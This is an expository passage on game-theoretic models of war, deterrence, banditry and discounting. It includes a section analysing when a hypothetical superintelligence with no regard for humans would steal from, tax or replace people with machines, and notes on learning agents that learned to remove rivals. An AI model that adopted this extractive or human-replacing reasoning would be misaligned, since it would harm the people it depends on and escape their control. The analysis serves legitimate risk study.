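Fearon takes each side's chance of winning as given in his model of a never-ending dispute, but in Powell's (1993) *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* it depends on how much each side spends on arms. In each period of a game with no end, two states divide their resources between arms and the things they value, and each decides whether to attack. Powell derives conditions that guarantee an equilibrium in which neither attacks. Each state deters the other by spending enough on arms to make an attack unprofitable. The states cannot bargain, and neither can pay the other to stay peaceful.

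*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) models conflict over time and finds that inefficiency rises with the weight rivals put on the future. It also rises with their initial resources, how fast those resources could grow and the effectiveness of conflict. Victory is worth more to patient rivals, so they spend more on trying to win. The model gives rivals no way to settle, so it does not show that patient rivals would choose conflict over a deal.

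In *Conflict without Misperception or Incomplete Information* (2000), Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas model rivals who can settle but may still fight, over a limited number of periods. Even though both sides know everything relevant about each other, conflict becomes more likely as the discount factor δ rises, meaning that they give more weight to the future. McBride and Skaperdas then derived the result for an endless dispute and tested it in a laboratory.

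### When war costs less than armed peace

In McBride and Skaperdas's model, rivals A and B contest a prize worth Y in every period, and they spend eA and eB on arms before they settle or fight. A war leaves only a share φ of that period's prize, but the winner takes all of Y in every later period and never has to arm again.

B wins with probability qB. Once the two sides have paid for this period's arms, fighting is worth qB[φY + δY/(1 − δ)] to B. If B instead settles for a payment S in every period, it gets S now and S − eB in each later period. The smallest payment that B will accept makes these two values equal:

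S = qB[φ(1 − δ) + δ]Y + δeB

The last term compensates B for having to keep buying arms. A needs the same amount with its own odds and its own arms costs. Because the two chances of winning add up to 1, A and B together need

[φ(1 − δ) + δ]Y + δ(eA + eB)

They can settle only if this is no more than Y. Rearranging shows that they fight when

δ > Y(1 − φ)/(eA + eB + Y(1 − φ))

This is the threshold C/(C + D), where the upfront loss C is the part of the prize that war destroys, and the later gain D is what both sides would otherwise spend on arms. The threshold doesn't depend on the odds of winning, so for given arms costs it is the same for equal and unequal rivals.

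Suppose the prize is worth 100, war destroys 30 of it once, each side spends 30 per period on arms, and the odds are even. The threshold is then 30/90, or one third:

| δ | Smallest share of the prize each side accepts | Value to each of armed peace | Value to each of war | Value to each of peace without arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 25 | 17.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.33 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 75 |
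| 0.5 | 57.5 | 40 | 55 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 68.75 | 80 | 155 | 200 |

At δ = 0.5, the two sides together need 115 out of a prize of 100, so no division satisfies both. Borrowing might help in a preventive war, but it would not help here, because war leaves the two sides with more in total than armed peace does. Peace without arms would be better than both war and armed peace at every δ.

A shorter time horizon makes war less attractive. If only one period remains after the present one, the survivor saves on arms only once, and the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.5. If two periods remain, it rises only to 0.37.

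### Why retaliation does not keep the peace

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation deters patient players from cheating. That threat does not protect an agreement to disarm, because a destroyed rival cannot retaliate, so patience encourages cheating instead. Suppose A and B have both disarmed and each gets 50 per period. If A then spends 30 on arms without warning and attacks, it is certain to win because B has no weapons. A gets 70 − 30 = 40 in that period, 10 less than under the agreement, and 100 in every later period, 50 more. Breaking the agreement is therefore worthwhile for A whenever δ is above 10/60, or about 0.17. At δ = 0.75, it brings A 340, compared with 200 for keeping the agreement.

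McBride and Skaperdas found much the same effect in earlier work where an agent drops out only after losing a series of smaller fights, so the result does not depend on a single decisive battle. It does depend on the two sides having no one to enforce a long-term agreement on arms. Courts, other institutions and outside guarantors can enforce one, but they are costly and take time to build. McBride and Skaperdas expect patient agents to have more reason to invest in them. Patience may therefore increase the temptation to fight where such institutions are absent and also make them more likely to appear, but the model covers only the first effect.

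### When rivals choose how much to arm

So far, arms costs have stayed the same whatever δ is. In an extension, McBride and Skaperdas let each side choose its spending, and A's chance of winning becomes

eAᵐ/(eAᵐ + eBᵐ)

The exponent m, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly spending affects the odds. If A spends twice as much as B, it wins with probability 0.67 when m is 1 and 0.59 when m is 0.5. In equilibrium each side spends

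(m/4) × [φ + δ/(1 − δ)] × Y

The expression in brackets, multiplied by Y, is the total value of what the winner of a war would get. It grows quickly with patience. If half of the current prize survives a war, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the total from 9.5 to 19.5 times the prize. Rivals who expect to settle spend just as much as if they expected to fight, because the settlement depends on what each could get by fighting.

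With the values used above and m equal to 1, each side spends 30 per period on arms at δ = 0.33, 42.5 at δ = 0.5 and 92.5 at δ = 0.75. At δ = 0.75, a lasting armed peace would cost the two sides a total of 185 per period in a dispute over 100, so they would need other income to pay for it, and war looks cheap by comparison. The threshold for war is again one third, but as δ rises above it, the case for fighting strengthens faster than it does with fixed arms costs. If m is 0.5, arms affect the odds less, so both sides buy fewer, and the threshold rises to 0.44.

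### A laboratory test

McBride and Skaperdas tested the version with fixed arms costs on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer paired the students anonymously. As in the table, the prize was 100 points per round, arms cost each student 30, and conflict caused a one-off loss of 30. Each student chose "split" or "flip", neutral words for settling and fighting. If both chose to split, each received 20 in every round. If either chose to flip, they fought, and a random draw picked the winner. The winner received 40 in the first round and 100 in any later round, while the loser lost 30 in the first round and then received nothing.

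After each round, the match continued with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Risk-neutral students should fight if this probability is above one third, so they should settle in single-round matches and fight in the others.

| Continuation probability | Chose conflict, all sessions | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 22% | 35% | 26% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 51% | 59% | 71% | 13% |
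| 0.75 | 66% | 73% | 57% | 68% | 8% |

The large increase between 0 and 0.5 appeared in every session, whether the probabilities rose over time (session 1), fell (session 2) or did both (session 3). The statistical tests treat all choices as independent, although each student made 12 or 24 of them. This is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent difference. The rates at 0.5 and 0.75 differed significantly only in session 1. The theory predicts no difference between them for risk-neutral players, because both probabilities are above the threshold. Risk-averse students might still settle at 0.5, where conflict pays only slightly more on average than settling.

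At a continuation probability of 0.75, about a third of choices were for settlement. This may be partly because one student's choice to flip was enough to start a conflict, so choosing to split often made no difference because the partner had chosen to flip. Given how often partners chose each option, a student who flipped instead of splitting lost about 11 points on average in a single-round match, but gained about 6 at a continuation probability of 0.5 and about 25 at 0.75. In the first two sessions 40 points were worth a dollar, so even the largest of these amounts was only about 64 cents.

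Of the 72 students, 39 chose conflict more often at continuation probabilities of both 0.5 and 0.75 than in single-round matches. Five never chose it, three always did, and four chose it most in single-round matches, where it paid least. In a questionnaire afterwards, 52 students wrote that they were more likely to choose conflict when the continuation probability was higher and explained why. Of these, 35 had chosen conflict more often at both probabilities than in single-round matches, compared with 4 of the other 20. McBride and Skaperdas take this as a sign that understanding the game led students to the predicted choice, though they acknowledge that the question may have suggested the answer.

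The design leaves out much of the problem that patient rivals face. Each student chose only once per match, and that choice fixed all later rounds, so nobody could settle first and attack later. Students also could not disarm, change their spending or bargain over the split. The results support the claim that people fight more when the gains from victory are likely to last longer. But the experiment varied only the chance of another round, as the prisoner's dilemma experiments did, so it does not show that naturally patient people are more warlike.

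### Lasting damage and cheaper arms

The result also depends on the assumption that war destroys part of the prize only once. McBride and Skaperdas do not work out what happens if the damage is permanent, but a small change to their model gives the answer. The winner now gets φY in every later period instead of Y. Settlement is possible if

Y(1 − φ) ≥ δ(eA + eB)

In the example, the two sides lose 30 in every period after a war and save 60 on arms in every later period. The threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.5. If they spend less on arms, they may never have a reason to fight:

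| Total spending on arms per period | War destroys 30 once | War destroys 30 in every period |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Conflict above δ = 0.33 | Conflict above δ = 0.5 |
| 40 | Conflict above δ = 0.43 | Conflict above δ = 0.75 |
| 20 | Conflict above δ = 0.6 | Settlement at every δ |
| 10 | Conflict above δ = 0.75 | Settlement at every δ |

If a war does one-off damage, agents who are patient enough always fight, however little they spend on arms. When the damage is permanent, they fight only if arms cost more per period than the war would destroy per period.

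Victory may also save less than the model assumes. If the winner has to keep spending 30 per period to control what it has won, or to defend it against someone else, D falls from 60 to 30 and the threshold rises to 0.5, even with one-off damage. The saving shrinks further if the winner would have benefited from what the rival produces.

Military budgets allow a rough estimate of the threshold. McBride and Skaperdas cite figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that put average military spending in 2007 at around 2.5% of national output. Suppose two countries fought over everything they produce, their total spending on arms were 2.5% of output, and a war would destroy half of one year's output. The threshold would then be 0.5/0.525, or about 0.95 per year, so governments with a discount rate below 5% would choose war. But if the war permanently reduced output by 2.5%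 or more, they would settle at every δ below 1. The calculation also overstates the gain from war, because a country that destroyed one rival would still have to arm against the others.

McBride and Skaperdas apply their argument to long wars that misjudgement cannot easily explain. Civil wars within medieval Italian cities such as Genoa often lasted for decades. In the First World War, the armies fought on after trench warfare had made it clear that neither side would win quickly. Each side may have continued in the hope of lasting dominance. McBride and Skaperdas also suggest that people who identify with the future of an ethnic group or with religious salvation value the distant future highly. They present their explanation as a complement to others. The cases do not separate the effect of a long view from the effects of hatred, fear or leaders' reluctance to admit failure, which could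 also have prolonged the fighting.

### Holding fire in a duel

An agent may also want to destroy a rival only to avoid being destroyed. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (Kehagias, 2023) isolates this motive in a game where two players each decide, in every round, whether to shoot the other. A shot kills with a fixed probability. Players receive 1 for every round they are alive and nothing for killing their opponent, so the only benefit of shooting is that it may stop the opponent from killing them.

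At every δ, the players are in equilibrium if both hold fire forever or if both shoot in every round. Trying to kill the opponent first is the best response to one who will shoot whatever happens, but shooting at an opponent who holds fire unless shot at only creates a danger.

Suppose each shot kills with probability 0.5. The table compares the value to one player of three situations:

| δ | Both hold fire | Both always shoot | The player starts shooting and the opponent shoots back from the next round |
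|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34 | 67 |

Retaliation can deter a first shot in the duel because that shot can miss. The surprise attack on a disarmed rival was certain to succeed, so the victim could not retaliate. If shots in the duel killed with probability 0.95, opening fire at δ = 0.9 would be worth 9.6, almost as much as the 10 from restraint.

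Suppose a player does not know whether the opponent always shoots or shoots only in retaliation. If each shot has a 0.5 chance of hitting, the player does better to wait one round when the chance that the opponent always shoots is below two thirds. This limit does not depend on the discount factor δ, because waiting against an opponent who always shoots and shooting at one who only retaliates risk the same permanent loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, patience reduced the trust players needed, because being cheated lowered their payoff for only one round.

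Kehagias also considers a reward for killing the opponent. Mutual restraint can still be worth more than mutual shooting if δ is close enough to 1, because the income from staying alive adds up over many rounds. Savings on arms or a larger share of a good would also recur in every round, however. If the survivor's income rises permanently by more than a certain share, opening fire is worthwhile even against an opponent who will retaliate. With a 0.5 chance of hitting, this share is half of δ, so the rise must exceed 25% at δ = 0.5 and 45% at δ = 0.9. A survivor who takes over the other half of an equally divided good doubles its income, which makes opening fire worthwhile at every δ. For smaller gains, patience favours restraint, the opposite of its effect in McBride and Skaperdas's model. In the duel, victory does not end any spending on arms, attacking requires no upfront sacrifice, and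 the main drawback of attacking is the risk of dying in a later round.

Kehagias shows that a plan in which both players hold fire until a given round and shoot from then on is never an equilibrium, whatever the starting round, because each does better by starting one round earlier. But if δ is high enough, it can be an equilibrium for players to shoot for a fixed number of rounds and then, if both are still alive, stop for good.

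### Attackers the agent has not seen

If there are only two players, one that destroys the other is safe. In reality, someone else may attack later, possibly because of the first strike. The "Dark Forest" argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, holds that a civilisation that detects another should strike it at once. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines how well such arguments hold up when an agent can never be sure it knows about everyone nearby. The agent wants to survive for as many steps as possible up to a fixed horizon and does not discount later steps.

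In one of Dam's examples, an agent has a 0.9 chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. A rival will attack it once in the next step whatever the agent does. If the agent strikes, the rival will keep attacking for as long as it exists. Each of the rival's attacks has a 0.5 chance of destroying the agent, while each of the agent's strikes has a 0.2 chance of destroying the rival. Of the six later steps, the agent will, on average, still exist at the start of 3.56 if it holds back and 3.34 if it strikes.

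Restraint is better here only because the horizon is long. Striking at once might prevent the rival's first attack, but it usually starts a longer fight. Applying Dam's rules to shorter horizons gives these expected numbers of steps:

| Later steps that count | Hold back | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.31 | 2.39 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| 6 | 3.56 | 3.34 |

Dam then adds an attacker that the agent has not observed. From the second later step onwards, it attacks regardless of what the agent does, and each attack succeeds with probability 0.5. Striking the known rival now becomes slightly better than holding back, with 2.65 expected steps compared with 2.62. The unseen attacker makes the agent less likely to survive into the later steps, when restraint would have helped, so it works like a lower continuation probability. Impatience has the same effect. Without the extra attacker,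 an agent that counted all six later steps would also strike if its δ were below about 0.58.

Unseen agents can also make striking the worse choice. Dam considers a rival that will attack in every later step and almost always succeed, so that striking it is clearly better if nobody else is involved. Other agents might punish the strike, or protect an agent that holds back. Dam calculates how likely it can be that an unseen agent acts at all before some belief about what it would do makes striking the worse choice:

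| Later steps that count | Limit if unseen agents might help | Limit if they never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

With a long horizon, even a small chance of outside involvement can undermine the case for striking, because a protector could keep the agent safe for many more steps, while destroying the rival still leaves the agent exposed to the ordinary 10% risk in each step. If no one would ever help, the length of the horizon hardly matters. These limits allow for the most unfavourable belief about unseen agents. When the probability is above the limit, the agent therefore cannot justify a strike without some view of how others would respond, although holding back is not necessarily better.

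That response can even protect the agent that strikes. In another example, a powerful unseen agent plans to attack the first agent unless it finds a better target elsewhere. If the first agent strikes its harmless neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak attacker, which reaches it before the powerful one. The powerful one then expects a lower chance of finding its target still in existence and attacks someone else. On average, the first agent is present at the start of 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. The values are contrived, because the powerful attacker must be almost indifferent between its two targets, but the example shows that striking a neighbour can prolong the striker's survival even if the neighbour poses no threat.

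## Exploiting or isolating a rival instead of destroying it

An agent strong enough to destroy its rival may have less expensive options. It can isolate the rival by cutting it off from exchange or from the disputed good, though this usually requires continued spending. It can also share the good with the rival, or let the rival keep producing and take part of what it makes. Destroying the rival costs more at the start but may save money later, like a war that ends arms spending. However, a destroyed rival produces nothing. A patient agent gives more weight to both the later savings and the lost production.

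### Destroying, isolating or sharing

Suppose that destroying the rival costs K once, isolating it costs k in every period starting now, and sharing with it costs s in every period. The concession s is a net figure: what the agent gives up minus what it gains by trading with the rival. Isolation costs k/(1 − δ) in total, so destruction is cheaper when

δ > 1 − k/K

If K is 10 and k is 1, destruction is cheaper than isolation when δ is above 0.9. Putting s in place of k gives the comparison with sharing. If s is 0.5, destruction is cheaper than sharing only when δ is above 0.95. The table shows total discounted costs, with gains as negative numbers:

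| δ | Destroy | Isolate | Share at a net cost of 0.5 | Share at a net gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100 | 50 | −50 |

These figures are hypothetical. Isolation is never the best choice here, whatever δ is, because the agent loses twice as much per period by isolating the rival as by sharing with it. If the rival insisted on a net concession of more than 1 per period, the agent would do best to isolate it when δ is below 0.9 and destroy it when δ is higher.

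The last column applies when the rival's trade is worth more than the concession, for example when the agent hands over 2 per period and gains 2.5 from trade. Sharing is then the best choice at every δ, and patience strengthens the case for it.

Isolation and destruction can both fail. Suppose an isolated rival has a 1% chance each period of breaking out and doing damage of 50 before the agent contains it again. This risk adds 0.5 to the expected cost of isolation per period and lowers the threshold for destruction from 0.9 to 0.85. If isolation is instead secure but destruction works only half the time, and the agent must isolate a rival that survives, the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

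### Learning agents that could remove a rival for a while

Isolating a rival may also require an upfront sacrifice, in which case patience favours it over leaving the rival alone. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment with learning agents at the AI company DeepMind that produced this pattern. Two agents shared a grid, and each earned a reward of 1 for every apple it collected. Apples grew back after a fixed time. The agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a set number of steps. Firing earned nothing directly, but a successful shooter had the apples to itself until the other agent returned.

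The agents learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. They fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when hits removed a rival for longer. Leibo and colleagues then varied the discount factor, which was normally 0.99 per step, and found that more patient agents, those with higher discount factors, learned to fire more readily. They think this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. When apples were so plentiful that one agent could not collect them all, even the patient agents did not learn to attack.

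Suppose an agent loses one apple per step for five steps while it aims at its rival, then gains an extra half apple per step during the 25 steps the rival is away. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the discounted loss is 4.1 apples and the discounted gain is only 2.7. With a δ of 0.99, the loss is 4.9 and the gain is 10.6.

The experiment is weak evidence about deliberate strategy, because each agent treated the other as part of its surroundings and did not reason about what the other was learning. Behaviour also depended on which skills were easy to learn. Agents with larger neural networks fired more, because hitting a moving rival is difficult. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, because they became better at dodging. In a second game, where two wolves earned more by catching prey together, agents with higher discount factors also cooperated less, but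 the paper does not explain why.

### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson used banditry to explain why a strong agent might limit what it takes from a weaker one. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he recalls reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but also suppressed other bandits and defeated the army of one known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits he drove out.

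A roving bandit takes what he can and moves on, so people have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A stationary bandit holds a territory and expects to rob the same people again, so he gets more in the long run by taking only part of their income, keeping other thieves away and paying for public goods that raise production. Olson calls this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest. McGuire and Olson (1998, first published 1996) likewise argue in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a bandit leader who can hold territory gains by limiting his theft.

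Suppose a ruler can either seize 1 now, after which people produce nothing more, or take a tax of 0.4 in every period. The tax is worth 0.4/(1 − δ), which is more than 1 when δ is above 0.6.

The ruler must also expect to stay in power. With a δ of 0.9, he prefers the tax only if his chance of staying in power each period is above two thirds. If he knows when his rule will end, restraint is worthwhile only if he can collect taxes for at least three periods. Olson concludes that an autocrat who expects a brief tenure gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield during that tenure.

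A patient ruler has reason not to confiscate subjects' property, but may still tax them heavily. Suppose a tax rate of t reduces output from 1 to 1 − t. The ruler's revenue is t(1 − t), which is highest when t is 0.5. The ruler gets 0.25, the subjects keep 0.25, and the other half of the possible output is lost. The ruler's best rate here does not depend on δ, though it could if lower taxes led people to invest and produce more later. Olson argues that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected as much as they could.

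An agent has reason to take less from an economy in which it also earns income. Olson makes this point about democratic majorities, whose earnings also fall when high taxes reduce output. In the example, a group that earned a fifth of all after-tax income would choose a tax rate of 0.375 instead of 0.5, and a group that earned half would not tax at all.

In a 2006 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Are stationary bandits better?*, the economist Tyler Cowen is not fully convinced by Olson's theory because much of it treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Even a ruler who expects to stay in power for a long time may destroy productive people if he wants above all to remake society or crush a class of enemies.

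### A superintelligence that lives off human output

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies Olson's argument to an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any person. The ASI in his model gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc, which people own, and can either trade for it or steal it. Thompson first assumes a government that can punish theft, then weakens the human position step by step.

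If people cannot punish the ASI but can move to the territory of a rival ASI, theft drives some of them away. If they are trapped, theft still reduces what the ASI can take later, because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce. In both cases the ASI can take S now and a smaller amount, s, in every later period, or it can take a moderate amount, T, in every period. It chooses the moderate amount if

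δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

This condition has the same form as the one for cooperation under grim trigger, although trapped people do not retaliate. If S is 1, T is 0.4 and s is 0, the threshold is 0.6, the same as for the stationary bandit. If people keep producing enough after the theft for the ASI to take 0.2 per period, the threshold rises to 0.75, so their willingness to keep working makes full confiscation more attractive. The ASI does not trade in either case, because paying for zinc always brings it less than stealing or taxing.

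Thompson expects an ASI to be patient because backups would let it outlive any human. A long life makes the ASI more likely to be there to collect later payoffs, but does not determine how much weight its objective gives them. A patient ASI also would not necessarily treat people well. Thompson compares it to a rational autocrat and applies the same logic to slavery, where the owner would provide food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract.

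In Thompson's bleakest case, the ASI has no long-term stake in people and only one chance to take from them. People move first. If they produce a large surplus, the ASI takes it all. If they produce only enough to live on, the ASI can steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. Suppose buying zinc is worth 0.5 to the ASI on delivery, and ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere is worth 0.3. The ASI pays in advance if it gives the later delivery a weight of at least 0.6. Otherwise it leaves people alone at subsistence. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

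Even here, the result requires the ASI to care about the near future. It also requires that the ASI be unable to force people to work or to take back its payment along with the zinc. The game allows neither, but an agent strong enough to take everything people own might be able to do both.

### When the weaker side is not worth keeping

The ASI in Thompson's model can take what people produce, but it cannot remove them and use their land, energy and materials itself. Adding that option can reverse the effect of patience. Suppose a stronger agent can seize 1 once, tax 0.4 in every period, or spend 1 now to replace the weaker side with machines that yield 0.6 in every later period:

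| δ | Seize everything once | Tax in every period | Replace the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 8 | 10.4 |

The agent seizes everything if δ is below 0.6, taxes if δ is between 0.6 and 0.875, and replaces the weaker side if δ is above 0.875. Replacement requires a sacrifice now for a later gain, so it appeals most to the most patient agents. If the machines yielded 0.4 or less per period, taxing would be better than replacement at every δ.

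Thompson gives a reason to expect that human output would be worth keeping. Even if the ASI could make zinc more efficiently than people, its computing power might be more valuable for harder tasks, such as designing nanomachines. It would then gain by leaving zinc to people, who have a comparative advantage in making it. But comparative advantage explains how two sides should divide work when both are present, and leaves out what the stronger side could do with the resources that keep the weaker side alive. If the land that supports people who produce 3 units of zinc could support machines that produce 5, the ASI may gain by replacing the people, provided the machines need little of its computing power.

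Olson argues that hunter-gatherers had little reason to hold slaves because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify the cost of guarding them. Guarding costs also weaken the case for taxing. If the ruler in the earlier example must spend 0.15 per period controlling its subjects, the tax nets only 0.25, and the threshold for preferring it to confiscation rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If control costs 0.4, no amount of patience makes the tax worthwhile.

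Thompson acknowledges that an ASI might not need human inputs. It would then have little reason to steal from people, but it could still harm them as a side effect of pursuing its goals. He suggests that people could pay it to cause less harm, if they could define and enforce such a deal cheaply enough. It is unclear what they could offer an agent that needs nothing from them. Thompson also concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot enforce rules, they cannot leave, and the ASI is impatient. That conclusion depends on human output being worth more to the ASI than the resources people use. If that output is worth less, a patient ASI may have the strongest reason to remove them.

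### Trade and settlement

Trade with a rival gives an agent a reason to keep that rival alive, but trade with outsiders can make the disputed good more worth fighting over. In *Trade openness and the settlement of domestic disputes*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015) study two equal groups in a small country that dispute its oil-producing land. Each group can use its labour to make butter or guns. In every period, the groups settle or fight, then trade at world prices. The terms of settlement and war are much the same as in McBride and Skaperdas's model, where war does one-off damage but gives the winner everything from then on and ends the need for arms.

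War is always an equilibrium because either group can start one alone. Settlement is an equilibrium only if neither group would gain by buying extra guns and attacking. Greater patience again makes this less likely, but the price of oil matters as well. Suppose a war destroys 10% of the current period's resources. The table applies the equations of Garfinkel and Syropoulos, measuring the value of the country's oil relative to what one group's labour could produce:

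| δ | Oil values at which settlement is impossible |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.3 to 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 20 |

In a country that exports oil, lower trade costs raise the price producers receive. At δ = 0.2, a rise in the oil's value from 2 to 3 makes settlement impossible, because both groups would put more labour into guns in every period of peace and the winner of a war would gain more. A rise from 4 to 6 makes settlement possible again, because both groups already put all their labour into guns, so armed peace cannot take up more of it, while the oil that a war would destroy keeps gaining value.

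War in this model does not disrupt foreign trade. Garfinkel and Syropoulos expect that allowing for such disruption would make fighting less attractive.

They note that their results fit the findings of Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, who studied civil wars and international trade in 2008 but had a different explanation for why trade might either prevent or encourage civil war. The prospect of losing foreign trade can deter groups from fighting, but access to foreign goods also makes it easier to endure a war that disrupts trade at home.

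## Present bias and zero discounting

A ruler who taxes a territory instead of plundering it has to make that choice again every year. A ruler who discounts exponentially and would rather tax than plunder next year will still prefer to tax when the year comes, but one with present bias may plan to spare next year's harvest and then seize it.

### Hyperbolic and β–δ discounting

Under hyperbolic discounting, a payoff t periods away has weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1, a payoff loses half its value if it comes next period instead of now, but only 9% if it comes in ten periods instead of nine.

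Economists often use a simpler form, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968. The agent discounts exponentially but also multiplies every later payoff by β, a number between 0 and 1. The weights are then 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. A lower β means a stronger present bias.

| Periods away | Exponential, δ = 0.9 | β = 0.6, δ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
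| 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.020 |

Hyperbolic discount weights eventually fall so slowly that receiving 1 in every period forever would have infinite value, which makes them awkward to use in models of endless disputes. The β–δ form gives the same stream a finite value. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, the stream is worth 6.4, compared with 10 without present bias (β = 1).

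Suppose an agent with these values can accept a settlement worth 10 in period five or hold out for one worth 13 in period six. Today, the agent prefers to hold out, because the extra period reduces the value of the larger settlement by only a tenth. When period five arrives, the agent settles, because it can have 10 at once and values 13 a period later at only 7.0. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* repeats an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would choose seven hours of tax paperwork on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches, they would rather put it off.

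### When the danger is uncertain

A discount rate that falls with delay can arise without impatience. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers a reward that an agent may lose while waiting for it. If the hazard rate (the risk of loss per unit of time) is constant and known, the agent should discount exponentially. If it is constant but unknown, the agent has to average over the possible rates, which makes its discount rate fall with delay.

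At a hazard rate of λ, the reward survives until time t with probability e^(−λt). Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are the most likely. The average chance of survival is then exactly hyperbolic, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out:

∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

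A simpler case shows why the rate declines. Suppose a settlement is equally likely to be fragile, with a 0.5 chance of surviving each year, or sturdy, with a 0.9 chance:

| Year | Chance that the settlement survives this long | Chance that it survives this year if it has lasted until now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

Fragile settlements tend to fail early, so one that has lasted ten years is almost certainly sturdy.

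However, Dasgupta and Maskin point out that this kind of uncertainty cannot explain why people put off their taxes, and predicts the opposite. An agent that sees the settlement survive becomes more patient. If the settlement brings 1 in each later year that it lasts, those years are worth 5 on average at the start and 7.8 after three years of peace, so the agent would refuse to invest 7 at the start but would do so after the three years. Some writers use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean a discount rate that is lower over long delays than over short ones, and others use it to mean a change of mind as a date approaches. Sozou's model produces only the lower rate.

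Dasgupta and Maskin attribute the change of mind to uncertainty about when a payoff will arrive. A side in a conflict might be able to wait for a small concession soon or a large one later, either of which could come early. At first, the chance of getting the large concession early is a good reason to wait for it. As time passes and neither arrives, that chance shrinks, and the side may do better to switch to the small concession. A side that stops holding out may therefore be responding to the lower chance of an early large concession rather than giving in to impatience. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges that suit such situations but lead to poor choices when payoffs arrive on a different schedule.

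Some evidence suggests that beliefs about risk matter. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes work by Taiki Takahashi and colleagues, who found that people's estimates of their chance of receiving a delayed reward fall hyperbolically with the delay. People whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply. This fits Sozou's account, though the correlation doesn't rule out impatience as another cause.

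### Higher thresholds for restraint and for war

With β–δ discounting, a later gain of D per period is worth βδD/(1 − δ) now. An upfront sacrifice of C is therefore worthwhile if

δ > C/(C + βD)

In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a player who defects against grim trigger gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later period. Present bias of β = 0.6 raises the minimum discount factor δ that sustains cooperation from 0.5 to 0.625. In McBride and Skaperdas's example of armed peace, each side loses 15 on average in the first period of a war and gains 30 in every later period. The same present bias raises the δ above which each side prefers war from one third to about 0.45.

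| β | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | δ above which rivals fight to end arms spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Present bias thus weakens both restraint and aggression aimed at long-run gains. With β = 0.6, an agent avoids a war at δ = 0.4 that an unbiased agent would start, but cheats at δ = 0.55, where an unbiased agent would cooperate. Preventive war also becomes less attractive, because the declining side has to fight now to avoid worse terms later. In the example where a rival's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the threshold δ for war rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

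Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, combine the two parameters into an effective discount factor:

βδ/(1 − δ + βδ)

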